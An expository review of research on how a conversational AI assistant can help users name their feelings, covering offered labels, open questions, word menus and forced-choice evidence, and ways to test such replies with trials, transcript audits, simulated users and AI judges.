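The transcripts suggest a possible reason. When the chatbot asked people to decide something, about 15% of their answers weren't decisions because people combined the options, for example, or said they didn't know. The chatbot almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a decision, but people worded these decisions about half a point less firmly, on a five-point scale, than their other decisions. One exchange in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration. People who received more demands for a decision reported more doubt at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for their initial doubt.

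This last result is a correlation, and indecisive people may both prompt more demands and end up more doubtful. It also concerns career choices rather than emotions. But someone who has just failed to find a word for a feeling is in a similar position to someone who can't choose a plan. If the assistant asks again, the user may produce a word mainly to satisfy it, and that word is no more reliable than a polite "yes" to a label the assistant offered. A survey form doesn't create this pressure, because nobody seems to be waiting for an answer.

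Repeated questions can also encourage rumination. Research by the psychologist Edward Watkins suggests that when people are dwelling on a problem, concrete questions about what happened and how tend to help more than abstract ones such as "Why do I always react like this?" Lieberman's group suspected that vividly recreating a scene revives the feeling, so concrete questions may carry a risk too. An assistant can ask what happened after the sister's call without asking the user to relive every minute of it.

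The prototype in *Narrative-Centered Emotional Reflection* lets users choose when to get more searching questions by pressing a "Deep Dive" button. A general assistant can offer a similar choice without a button by asking, after two or three questions, whether the user wants to keep talking about this or do something else.

### When the answer is "I don't know"

People with alexithymia may be more willing than others to answer open questions, contrary to what we might expect. In Singh and colleagues' study, participants with higher alexithymia scores were less likely to use the quick form, which suggests that they wanted more room to work out what they felt. This is weak evidence, because only three of the 33 participants had high scores and the result barely reached significance (p = .045) in an analysis with 14 predictors. Participants had also just seen a list of emotion words, which an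 open question in a chat doesn't provide.

The question may not get a useful answer. Suppose the assistant asks, "What were you feeling while you sat there?" and the user replies, "I don't know. Nothing, really." This could be a sign of alexithymia, but most people will say something like it when they are tired, numb or unwilling to talk about it. The assistant can't tell from one message which explanation is right, and doesn't need to. It should accept the answer and not rephrase the question.

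The assistant can next ask something that the user could answer without identifying an emotion. It could ask for a fact, as in "What did she say when she told you?", or about an urge, as in "Was there anything you felt like doing?" An answer like "I wanted to drive somewhere and not tell anyone" would be informative even if the user never names the feeling behind it. Asking about the body can help too, as long as the assistant doesn't insist that the news caused whatever the user notices.

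These questions assume less about the user's emotions, but they can be more intrusive. One participant in Singh and colleagues' study didn't mind sharing the name of an emotion but worried about revealing the reasons for it. From someone like that, "I don't know" may be a polite way to say "I'd rather not tell you", and asking for details would make things worse. The assistant can make it easy to decline by saying, "You don't have to go into it, but what happened after she told you?"

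If the user still wants a word, the assistant has good reason to offer a tentative one, or a short list, based on the user's own description. If they don't want one, it can let the subject go. Hendricks suggests a useful sentence for therapists whose clients can feel something but can't describe it: "You have a sense of a something right there with no words yet." In a chat, "It doesn't need a name tonight" would be more natural.

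### When the feeling seems obvious

An open question can sound evasive or even cold. If a user writes "My dog died this morning", most people would find "How did that make you feel?" absurd. The user would have to explain something any friend would understand, and may be reminded of a bad imitation of a therapist. Ten participants in the study by Tarvirdians and colleagues were frustrated that their chatbot only asked questions or had expected it to give advice as well. One complained that it "is only trained to ask questions".

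An assistant can respond warmly to an event without naming an emotion or asking the user to name one. If a user says their dog has died, the reply "I'm so sorry. How long did you have him?" shows that the assistant understands the death matters. It also leaves room for feelings the assistant might not expect, such as relief after a long illness or guilt about having put the dog down.

The same approach works for the user in the car. The assistant could say, "That's a hard thing to hear from your sister, when you'd wanted it too. What was that hour like?" This acknowledges what happened before asking a question. It assumes the news was hard to hear, but the user more or less said so by describing an hour in a parked car and calling themselves upset.

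## Giving the user several words to choose from

If the user answers an open question with only "I don't know", and no single word seems likely enough to offer, the assistant can suggest several: "Was it jealousy, disappointment, embarrassment, some mix of those, or something else?" Like a single label, a list gives the user vocabulary, but the user still has to compare the words with the feeling and decide. The list also shows that the assistant hasn't settled on an answer.

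However, the assistant decides which words the user sees. Most of the evidence on how much this choice matters comes from a long-running debate about photographs of faces.

### Wheels, grids and mood logs

Menus of emotion words are much older than chatbots. Researchers use one called the Geneva Emotion Wheel, which the psychologist Klaus Scherer developed. Its current version arranges 20 emotion words in a circle by how pleasant each emotion is and how much control it involves. Each word has a row of circles next to it, and people mark a larger circle for a stronger feeling. In the middle of the wheel, they can answer that they felt no emotion or write in a different one.

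The Mood Meter, from the Yale Center for Emotional Intelligence, is a colored grid that many schools use. People first decide how pleasant and how energetic they feel, which puts them in one of four quadrants, and then look for a word there. Apple's Health app works similarly. Users move a slider from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant", pick words from a list, and say what is affecting them most.

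Research surveys on phones often ask people to rate every word instead. In *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity*, each survey listed 27 emotion words in random order, each with a slider from 0 to 100. The user in the car would find "ashamed", "humiliated" and "discouraged" on this list, but not "envious", "jealous" or "disappointed". The current Geneva wheel has "shame" and "disappointment" but no "envy".

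A conversational assistant can avoid these gaps because the model generates words for the particular person and event. But users may also take those words more personally. People are unlikely to take offense at "envy" on a printed wheel, since everyone gets the same wheel. If an assistant includes it in a list of three, the user can infer the assistant's guess that they might be envious. A short list also leaves out any word the model didn't generate, whereas someone looking through 100 words may find one that no designer would have predicted.

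### The argument over forced choice

In classic studies of facial expressions, Ekman and others showed people photographs and asked them to pick the best word from a short list, such as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Psychologists call this method forced choice. People in many countries chose the expected words far more often than chance, which became important evidence for basic emotions. In 1994, the psychologist James Russell argued that forced choice had produced some of the agreement.

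The words on the list can strongly affect which one people choose. Most people called the same standard "anger" face contempt when given one list, disgust when given another and frustration when given a third. When the list included "anger", "frustration" and some other words, only about one person in eight chose "anger". Forced choice can make people agree on the wrong word or keep them from agreeing on the right one.

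Ekman replied the same year, pointing to similar results from studies in which people matched faces to short stories or described the faces in their own words, as Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) recount. His company, the Paul Ekman Group, also cites a study by Haidt and Keltner in which people in rural India and the United States gave similar interpretations of faces when describing them freely. *The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* compared forced choice with free description and concluded that forced choice gives valid results.

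More recent experiments support Russell's concern. Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019), in *Words are a context for mental inference*, showed people still emoji, animated emoji and photographs of eyes. They were more likely to infer the expected mental state if they had words to choose from. *Words matter when inferring emotions* (2023) repeated this with 64 German speakers and added short clips of whole faces. Participants first wrote their own word for each item, then saw everything again with a list. The odds of an expected answer were roughly twice as high with the list for whole faces, and the difference was far larger for eyes.

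Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the list always came second. Participants could also rule out words that obviously didn't fit. But these explanations don't make the results less relevant to an assistant, since a user can also arrive at "envy" by ruling out the other two words.

Agreement on a label also doesn't show that people have detected an emotion. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* notes that people agree about as well on the "emotions" in neutral faces, and even in letters of the alphabet, as on those in facial expressions. They may be thinking about how people would normally label such a thing. Likewise, a user who picks "envy" may be naming what anyone would be expected to feel when a sister gets the job, rather than what they feel themselves.

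According to Russell's *Facial expressions of emotion*, both sides accept at least that people everywhere can infer something from a face. An assistant's designer doesn't need to know how much more is universal. For a menu, the important result is that a list can change people's answers even when they are judging the same thing.

Applying this to a user's own feelings is an inference, because judging a stranger's face is a different task. As with offered labels, people who are unsure what they feel are probably the easiest to sway.

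### Adding "none of these"

Letting people answer that none of the words is correct removes much of the problem. With that option, participants in *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001) still agreed on the expected emotions more often than chance, but they no longer agreed on wrong ones. When they saw an unfamiliar expression that the list didn't cover, they chose "none".

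A user in a chat can always type something the assistant didn't offer, so the choice is never forced in the same sense. But ignoring all the options can feel like refusing to answer, and saying "none of those" is easier when the assistant has already suggested it. "Or none of those, and that's fine too" is slightly better than "something else", which may seem to require the user to say what they feel instead.

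The same study found that adding four more emotion words didn't change the pattern of agreement. This is only one result, and it concerns faces, but it suggests that a longer list wouldn't by itself make answers much more accurate. An assistant can therefore keep its lists short so they are easier to read.

The order in which an assistant lists emotion words may affect which one the user chooses. In a 1987 survey study, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found that people choosing the most important qualities for a child from a printed list favored those near the top. People who hear a list often favor the last items instead, which could also happen with voice assistants. A model will probably tend to write its best guess first, so in text the order would give that guess a further advantage.

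Across many users, shuffling the words prevents word-order bias from always favoring the model's guess. It doesn't remove the bias for any one user, who still sees some word first. Ordinary software should do the shuffling, because a language model told to use a random order may still produce some orders more often than others.

### Choosing a word or finding one

Choosing a word from a list seems easier than thinking of one, but few experiments have compared the two directly. Lieberman and colleagues supplied the words in their classic brain-imaging study, while Nook and colleagues had participants think of their own. The studies differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which method is better. *How Putting Feelings into Words Reduces Our Emotional Experiences* describes the best way to run labeling experiments as an open question.

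Experiments up to 2018 showed a rough pattern. People who chose among supplied words tended to react less strongly straight away. When labeling helped only later, people had nearly always produced the words themselves. In a 1993 study by Mendolia and Kleck, for example, people who talked about their emotions after an upsetting film reacted more strongly at first. When they watched the film again 48 hours later, their bodies reacted less and they felt more positive.

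If this pattern is real, a menu might suit a user who wants relief now, and an open question might be better for one who will still be thinking about the job next week. Supplied words could work faster because they take less effort, or because getting them from someone else feels like support. A person's own words might help for longer because they fit the situation better. But nobody has tested these explanations properly. People in the studies with delayed effects were also often facing something they truly feared, such as a live tarantula, so the difference may come from the strength of the feeling.

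Later experiments by Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory are another exception to this pattern. Labels supplied by the researchers increased people's distress at milder pictures, so offering a menu of words isn't a safe way to name a mild feeling.

In those experiments, people's difficulty describing their feelings was unrelated to how well labeling worked, though we might expect supplied words to help people with this difficulty most. The researchers had excluded people with psychiatric disorders, so severe difficulties may have been rare. Participants also found a surprisingly good fit with only two words to choose from. The researchers may have picked the pairs well, or people may come to feel that a word fits because they chose it.

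Evidence about effort is just as limited. Mokhtari, Jahani and A'lam Hakkakan (2025) found no relationship between how many emotion labels people produced and their inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a response). They counted words but didn't measure how tiring it was to think of them, so the result doesn't show that finding a word is easy.

If the assistant only needs to know how bad the user feels, it doesn't need to offer a list of words. In *Using Freely Generated Labels Instead of Rating Scales to Assess Emotion* (2025), people described their current emotion several times in their own words, and the positivity of these words closely matched their ratings of how pleasant they felt. A list is worth using when it helps the user tell one unpleasant feeling from another.

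### Two menus for the user in the car

An assistant could ask the user in the car, "Is it envy, jealousy or resentment?" All three words imply that the user minds their sister having the job, so whichever one the user picks will seem to confirm the assistant's interpretation.

The assistant could instead ask, "Is it envy, disappointment in yourself, or just tiredness?" Envy is about the sister, disappointment is about the user's own performance, and tiredness may have little to do with the job. With these options, the user's answer can show that the assistant was wrong.

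Suppose 100 people send the same message. Forty feel envious, 30 are disappointed in themselves and 30 are mostly exhausted. If they all get the first menu, and those whose feeling isn't on it choose at random, the results would look like this:

| First menu | People who choose it | Second menu | People who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 60 | Envy | 40 |
| Jealousy | 20 | Disappointment in yourself | 30 |
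| Resentment | 20 | Tiredness | 30 |

With the first menu, all 100 people appear to resent or envy their sister, although 60 don't. The difference between the menus would be smaller in practice, because some users would reject the first menu and some would choose wrongly from the second. But the second menu at least lets most of these people answer accurately.

The second menu should also steer users less, because its options don't all suggest the same interpretation. Someone who reads "envy, jealousy or resentment" has to think about the sister to answer. On the constructionist view, each word might also help turn a vague unpleasant state into a feeling about her. The second menu directs some attention to the sister, but its other two options offer different explanations.

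The wording still matters. "Just" makes tiredness sound trivial, and "disappointment in yourself" could suggest self-criticism to someone who hadn't blamed themselves. The options also need to be plausible. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* points out that people can easily identify a display of amusement if the alternatives are anger, sadness and boredom. "Is it envy, delight or boredom?" would have the same fault if only envy were plausible, because the question would effectively offer a single label.

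The words should also be about equally strong. *“Grumpy” or “furious”?* found that the strength of an emotion word changes how people judge the emotion in a face. If a menu pairs "slightly tired" with "consumed by envy", a user who feels very bad may choose envy because it is the only strong option.

An assistant can avoid some of these problems by describing the possibilities without emotion words: "Is it more that she's the one who got it, that you feel you let yourself down, or that you're worn out? It could be a mix, or none of those." The user can then choose a reason and decide later whether to name the feeling.

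### Rules for composing a menu

Little of this evidence comes from people discussing their own lives with an assistant, so most of the rules below are at least partly inferred.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Use about three options. | Inference. A short list is quicker to read, and four extra words made little difference in judgments of faces. |
| Make the options different interpretations of what happened. | Inference from how lists change people's answers about faces. |
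| Keep the options plausible and about equally strong. | Research on faces supports both points. Applying them to a user's own feelings is an inference. |
| Let the user combine options. | Direct evidence that people often report several emotions about one event. |
| Include a way to reject all of them. | Direct evidence for faces, and an inference for a user's own feelings. |
| Vary the order. | Direct evidence from printed surveys, and an inference for chat. |

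Researchers increasingly let people report mixed feelings. In *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, people could describe their current state with up to five words. In *Children's and Adolescent's Use of Context in Judgments of Emotion Intensity*, Leitzke, Cochrane and colleagues (2024) let adults pick as many of 27 emotion words as they liked for each picture of a situation, to avoid the bias of forced choice. An assistant that offers several words and then asks "Which one is it?" loses any mix of feelings, but it can keep it by asking "Does any of that fit?", which lets the user answer "the first one, and a bit of the last."

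If the assistant saves the user's choice, the note should show that it came from a menu: "Chose 'worn out' from three options."

### When the words don't line up across languages

Translating a list of emotion words can blur the distinctions between them. The German version of the eyes test in *Words matter when inferring emotions* used "besorgt" for both "worried" and "concerned", and "misstrauisch" for both "distrustful" and "suspicious". German thesauruses list "fröhlich" (cheerful) as a synonym for both amusement and happiness. Oddly, participants in the study recognized a few emoji, such as the one for excitement, better in their own words than with the list, perhaps because one German word can fit several emotions that the English-speaking designers had separated.

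Other languages make distinctions that English doesn't. Dutch has two common words for envy. "Benijden" is closer to admiring and wanting what someone has, while "afgunst" includes ill will towards them. A Dutch user in the same car might readily admit to "benijden" but be hurt if the assistant suggested "afgunst". If the assistant writes its menu in English and then translates "envy", it has to choose between the two, possibly without noticing.

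Custom also affects which emotions people mention. *Words matter when inferring emotions* describes a comparison of sympathy cards that found more negative words in German cards and more positive ones in American cards. A list of choices that always includes a hopeful word might seem kind to an American user but evasive to a German one.

People from different cultures can differ in how they think about emotions as well as in the words they use, and a menu of words can make their thinking seem more similar than it is. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, people described faces in their own words. Americans used the expected emotion word or a synonym 73% of the time, but the answers of the Hadza, who live in Tanzania, matched those expectations only weakly. About 30% of the Hadza's answers didn't refer to a mental state, compared with 3% of the Americans'. In another study, Americans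 and Himba people from Namibia sorted photographs of faces into piles by emotion. Their piles were closer to the expected pattern when the researchers supplied emotion words.

An assistant should offer emotion words in the language the user is writing in, and accept a word from any other language they know. It can also describe situations. In the University of Kansas article *Researcher examines the ties between language and emotion*, the psychologist Katie Hoemann notes that people can recognize a feeling they have no word for if someone describes a situation and asks, "Have you ever felt like this?" A word is quicker, as she says, but only if both people mean the same thing by it.

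### Children and people with fewer words

Children also need simpler words to choose from. Doyle et al. (2021) cite evidence that children come to see distinct emotions in faces as they learn words such as "anger" and "disgust". A seven-year-old who knows "mad", "sad" and "scared" may choose "resentful" because it is new and sounds grown-up, or may pick whichever word they recognize.

Children may not apply even familiar words as adults do. Leitzke and colleagues had to drop two of their "anger" pictures because fewer than half of the children who checked them chose "mad", although adults had seen anger in them. Rating scales can be difficult for children too. The children in the researchers' first experiment were about eight on average, and 16 of the 56 were excluded because they had rated faint expressions as more intense than strong ones. No teenagers or adults were excluded for this reason.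 With a child, an assistant may learn more by asking "What happened next?" than by presenting a list or asking for a rating.

Adults can also have trouble with standard lists. *Facial affect recognition in context in adults with and without TBI*, which concerns traumatic brain injury, argues that forced-choice tests may partly measure how well people can match their thoughts to the available answers. People's emotional vocabularies differ a little, so someone can score poorly without misreading an emotion. An assistant should be just as careful in judging a user who can't choose from its list, because they may know quite well what they feel, but not in those words.

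### A form in the middle of a conversation

The main practical objection to menus of emotion words is that they make a conversation feel like a questionnaire. For example, a user might describe spending an hour in a parked car, and the assistant would reply with a multiple-choice question. Clickable buttons make answering faster, but they strengthen this impression and can make a mixed answer seem like a mistake.

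Research with repeated surveys gives some reasons to take the objection seriously. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* warns that such surveys are a burden, that people who lose motivation may give superficial answers, and that thinking about emotions many times a day may change them. Even a single rating may have an effect. In a 2013 experiment, Kassam and Mendes found that angry people had a lower heart rate if they had rated their anger. Rating shame didn't reduce heart rate in the same way.

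People don't always dislike forms, though. Participants in the study by Singh and colleagues used the quick form for most of their entries. But they had opened an app to record a mood, while someone telling a story to an assistant hasn't asked for a form and would soon tire of a menu after every message.

Offering several words is worth the interruption when the user wants a word, can't find one, and would act differently depending on the answer. If the user in the car asks, "Should I tell her how I feel?", it matters whether they resent her or are disappointed in themselves. One sentence with three possibilities would then help more than another open question. But if they write, "I don't know. I just want to go home," the assistant can reply, "Then go home. You've had a long day," without finding out which word fits.

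## Testing which way of naming is better

Much of the advice so far applies results from studies that used photographs, spiders and questionnaires to conversations with an assistant. A developer could test this advice directly with a randomized trial, in which software assigns each user by chance to one way of replying. If the groups are large enough, they will start out similar on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the replies.

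### Five versions of one reply

For the user in the car, only one sentence would change:

| Group | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | "You're feeling envious." |
| Tentative guess | "I wonder if you're feeling envious." |
| Open question | "What are you feeling?" |
| Menu | "Is it envy, disappointment in yourself, tiredness, a mix, or none of those?" |
| No naming | "You congratulated her, and then you sat there for an hour." |

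Every version would open with "That's hard news when you'd applied for it too" and close with "Tell me more if you'd like to." The open question and the menu ask for an answer, so without the shared ending, people in those two groups might write more than the others just because they were asked, and the extra writing could change how they feel.

The model should choose its words before software picks which of the five sentences to insert. For each message, it would supply a best guess and two alternatives. This would keep it from picking a milder word whenever it has to state the emotion flatly. Researchers would also know which word people in the no-naming group would have seen. Among users for whom the guess was wrong, they could then compare those who read it with those who didn't.

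Later turns are harder to keep the same across groups, because they depend on what the user writes. The assistant could follow one rule in every group, such as using only emotion words that the user has used. Researchers would have to check the transcripts, since a model may not follow such rules, as happened with the career chatbot in the study by Nepal and colleagues.

Other researchers have achieved this kind of control. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, everyone talked to the same model for eight turns and only the banner above the chat varied. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used three exercise coaches built on GPT-4o with the same core content but different levels of empathy. By contrast, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a chatbot with surveys alone, so its results can show whether the conversation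 helped but not which sentences did.

Participants should describe something that recently upset them and rate how upset they are before seeing the reply. Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory found opposite effects for intense and milder pictures, and an average over all users could hide a similar split. The analysis should include everyone in their randomly assigned group, even those who rejected the word or stopped replying, because removing them could make the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the replies.

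### What to measure

Researchers should measure distress at least twice after the reply, once straight away and once several days later, because an early effect can fade or reverse. In the breakup trial, 62% of the chatbot group and 19% of the control group reported a sudden insight just after the session. Seven days later, the figures were 56% and 23% among people who answered the follow-up. If people who felt worse were less likely to answer, such figures look too good, so researchers should also compare dropout between groups.

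Crystallization predicts that naming a feeling makes it harder to change, which could happen even if distress is low after the reply. To test this, software could ask everyone a day later to rate their distress, write down one other believable way of seeing what happened, and then rate their distress again. If distress fell by 1.0 point in the no-naming group and 0.6 in the statement group, reappraisal would have reduced distress 40% less after a flat statement than after no naming.

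Researchers should also record whether users adopt the offered word, change it, reject it or ignore it. In the PAIR study, Quan and colleagues found that valence rose by 0.56 points on average in sessions without a correction and fell by 0.27 in sessions with one. Wrong readings may have caused the fall, but the app asked for corrections only when participants already felt poorly understood, so those conversations may have been going badly for other reasons.

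A model could do some of this coding, but people would need to check it. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used GPT-6.1 Sol to detect when users disputed what an assistant had said. The model found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public set of conversations.

Users' vocabulary in later conversations shows whether a word lasts. Suppose the model picks "envious" for some users in both groups, but doesn't show it to those in the no-naming group. If 20% of the users who read the word use it the following week, compared with 8% of those who didn't, showing the label would have increased the share using it by 12 percentage points. The assistant must not use the word in the meantime, so its memory has to leave out its own guesses. Researchers could also count how many different emotion words people use, though this doesn't measure emotional granularity.

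Finally, users who feel misunderstood may stop talking to the assistant, however accurate it is. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for the chatbot made them feel. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated every reply for empathy after the conversation. Rating every reply in this test too would show whether any difference came from the sentence that was changed.

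Whether users feel understood is a poor measure by itself. The 13 people who used the exercise coaches for six weeks struggled to tell them apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet their step counts rose more with the empathetic versions. With so few people, the difference in step counts could be a fluke, but users' opinions of a chatbot are still no substitute for measuring its effects on them.

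Six outcomes and ten possible pairs of groups give up to 60 comparisons. Even if the five replies were equally good, about three comparisons would reach the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Researchers should therefore publish their choice of main outcome and comparisons before they start. Distress several days later is a good main outcome, because a reply that soothes someone for only ten minutes hasn't helped them much.

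### Isolating the suggestion effect

If people in the statement group end up reporting more envy, the assistant may have recognized their envy or suggested it. The skin-conductance experiment by Hollis and colleagues separated these by giving people different interpretations of the same kind of signal. A conversation allows a gentler version, in which chance decides between two words that the user already considers partly true:

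1. The user describes the event, then privately rates several emotions from 1 to 7. The assistant makes no guess until they have finished, much as PAIR withheld its estimates.
2. Software finds the two emotions with the highest ratings, such as disappointment at 5 and envy at 3.
3. The assistant offers one of them, chosen at random: "I wonder if there's some envy in this."
4. The user privately rates all the emotions again.

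The results for the second-ranked word might look like this, averaged over many users:

| Word the assistant offered | Second-ranked word before | Second-ranked word after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second-ranked word | 3.0 | 4.1 | +1.1 |
| The first-ranked word | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |

The suggestion effect is 1.1 − 0.3, or 0.8 points. The 0.3 is the change in the rating when nobody offers the word. People may notice more envy as they talk about the event, for example, or may use the scale inconsistently. This change affects both groups equally, so subtracting it leaves the effect of the offer.

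However, the comparison group also heard an emotion word. If hearing "disappointment" makes envy seem less likely, it will lower their envy ratings, and 0.8 will be too high. If it raises those ratings by evoking related feelings, 0.8 will be too low. A third group that hears no emotion word would show which is happening.

The calculation also can't show whether people felt more envious or only said they did. Telling them that the assistant won't see their second ratings should reduce answers given out of politeness. A third set of ratings several days later would also help, because people who were only going along with the assistant would have little reason to repeat its word by then.

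### When the first rating changes the result

Rating envy, shame and disappointment already involves putting feelings into words, so everyone in this experiment does some affect labeling before the assistant replies. Kassam and Mendes found in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion* (2013) that even this much can matter, at least for angry people. To make participants angry, an evaluator who sounded annoyed and incompetent criticized how they counted backwards by sevens or thirteens. About half of the participants rated their emotions before and after the task. The others answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam.

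The volume of blood the heart pumped each minute rose much less in people who rated their emotions than in those who answered questions about technology (0.35 against 1.74). The groups had only 17 and 18 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the technology questions are a good model for what to ask a control group.

To check for this problem, half of the users could answer neutral questions instead of rating their emotions. These users would have no first- or second-ranked word, so for this check the model would propose two mild words for every user based on their messages, and software would offer one at random. Researchers could fairly compare the final ratings alone, because random assignment would make the groups similar.

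Suppose people who rated their emotions first give a word an average final rating of 4.0 when the assistant offers it and 3.2 when it doesn't. Among people who answered neutral questions instead, the averages are 4.5 and 3.1. The suggestion effect is then 0.8 with a first rating and 1.4 without one, so rating their feelings first seems to have reduced the assistant's influence on people. Most users don't fill in a form before they start chatting, so 1.4 would be the better estimate for them.

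### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists (80% power). If *d* is 0.3, each group needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people. If distress ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a *d* of 0.3 is a difference of 0.45 points.

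Halving the difference a study aims to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to detect a difference of 0.15. The formula gives 697 people per group for that difference, and they recruited 700.

With five groups, researchers will usually want several comparisons. The simplest way to limit false alarms is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the number of people needed to detect the same difference of 0.3:

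| Planned comparisons | Threshold for each | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 5% | 175 | 875 |
| Each way of naming against no naming | 1.25% | 248 | 1,240 |
| All ten pairs | 0.5% | 296 | 1,480 |

If a fifth of the participants don't return for the follow-up, the 248 must rise to 310. The true difference may also be smaller than 0.3, since a statement and a guess contain the same emotion word. Detecting differences of 0.15 in all ten pairs would take about 5,900 people, which is a lot for a university but not for a company with millions of users.

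The suggestion effect may be easier to detect. If changes in the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, an effect of 0.8 points is half a standard deviation, and 63 people per group are enough to detect it. Testing whether a first rating changes the suggestion effect takes roughly four times as many people as detecting a suggestion effect the same size as that change.

### Auditing transcripts

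Developers don't need a trial to find out how often an assistant names feelings that users haven't mentioned. They can read a random sample of conversations, with users' permission. Two people would independently record whether each reply attributes a feeling to the user, whether the user had already named it, whether the assistant's word is stronger than the user's, and whether the user had rejected it earlier. They should also count implied feelings, such as the guilt in "You're not a bad sister."

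Suppose they find unprompted attributions in 80 of 400 replies. The rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 24%, which is precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate in the next version of the assistant.

Existing coding schemes cover some of this. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the contents of supportive replies into ten tactics. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 paraphrased the person in at least 97% of their replies and validated their feelings in at least 90%, but asked a question in 11% or fewer. These older models were writing a single reply to a Reddit post, which leaves little reason to ask anything. The scheme counts "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" as paraphrasing and has no separate code for whether the person had mentioned feeling overwhelmed or the writer had guessed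 it.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) has codes that could fill this gap. Some of them record whether a message implies an emotion without stating it, whether a question is open or closed, and how closely the reply matches the user's wording.

An audit shows what the assistant does, but it can't show whether the attributions were right or how they affected anyone.

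### Simulated users with a hidden feeling

A developer can also have a second model play the user. The developer might instruct it to play someone who is disappointed about the job, doesn't envy their sister, and doesn't mention either feeling at first. Unlike with a real user, the developer then knows which feeling the character has, and can run thousands of conversations without upsetting anyone.

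*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests emotional-support chatbots with simulated users. One insists that she is fine and just tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days and has given away her cat. The model playing her can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A developer could use this to have the same user reject the word "envious" gently in one branch and angrily in another, and see whether the assistant drops the word in both.

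Running each test once isn't enough. When Chacón Sartori repeated identical tests five times, even the most consistent of three chatbots scored from 2 to 10 out of 10 on one measure of crisis handling.

Simulated users also don't behave much like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76, while people scored 93 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely objected to the assistant's mistakes, and rated it too highly. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) similarly says that simulated help-seekers seldom resist advice or hold things back.

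The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least faithful for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

Huang's study is the most relevant to wrong labels. It used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's next message with one from a model simulating the user. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Luna's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the assistant correct and 49% if not, compared with 19% and 24% for real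 users. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall.

A simulator with a hidden feeling is likely to have the same problem. Its instructions contain the word "disappointed", so it can easily correct an assistant that says "envious", whereas the user in the car doesn't know which word is right. A test with simulated users could therefore make wrong labels look much less influential than they are. Instructions that describe only the user's thoughts and bodily sensations, without the emotion word, might help a little. But a simulator has no feeling for the word to change, so it can test the assistant's behavior but not a label's effect on a person.

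### AI judges and empathy scales

Reading thousands of transcripts takes a long time, so developers often have a model score them, usually for empathy. One widely used scale is EPITOME, from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020), by Sharma, Miner and colleagues. It scores a reply from 0 to 2 each for emotional reactions, which express the responder's own warmth or concern; interpretations, which communicate an understanding of what the other person feels; and explorations, which try to find out more.

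Separating interpretations from explorations is useful here because it is close to separating replies that offer a label from replies that ask for one. People also find explorations much easier to score, because spotting a question takes less judgment than deciding whether a reply shows understanding. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts score conversations on several scales and measured their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The typical pair of experts reached .76 on explorations and only .29 on interpretations.

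Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another on most measures, and better than crowdworkers did. It did poorly at recognizing when a reply dismissed someone's emotions (.17). The experts were a poor guide to what support-seekers felt. The seekers had rated the replies they received on six measures, and their agreement with the experts was typically only .11.

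Other studies found that AI judges are too generous. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four AI judges' ratings of replies to 1,000 conversations with those of clinical experts. The judges ranked the models that wrote the replies in roughly the same order as the experts, but scored their empathy 0.6 to 0.8 points too high on a five-point scale. In *EMPATH*, scores dropped on 10 of 19 measures when the judge answered five pass-or-fail questions instead of giving an overall mark.

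Newer AI judges may be better, but the problem remains. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews evidence that their scores mix up how a reply sounds with how good it is, and change with the wording of their instructions. *SPLIT* (2026), which tested supportive replies in English and Ukrainian, found only weak agreement between AI judges and people on empathetic accuracy.

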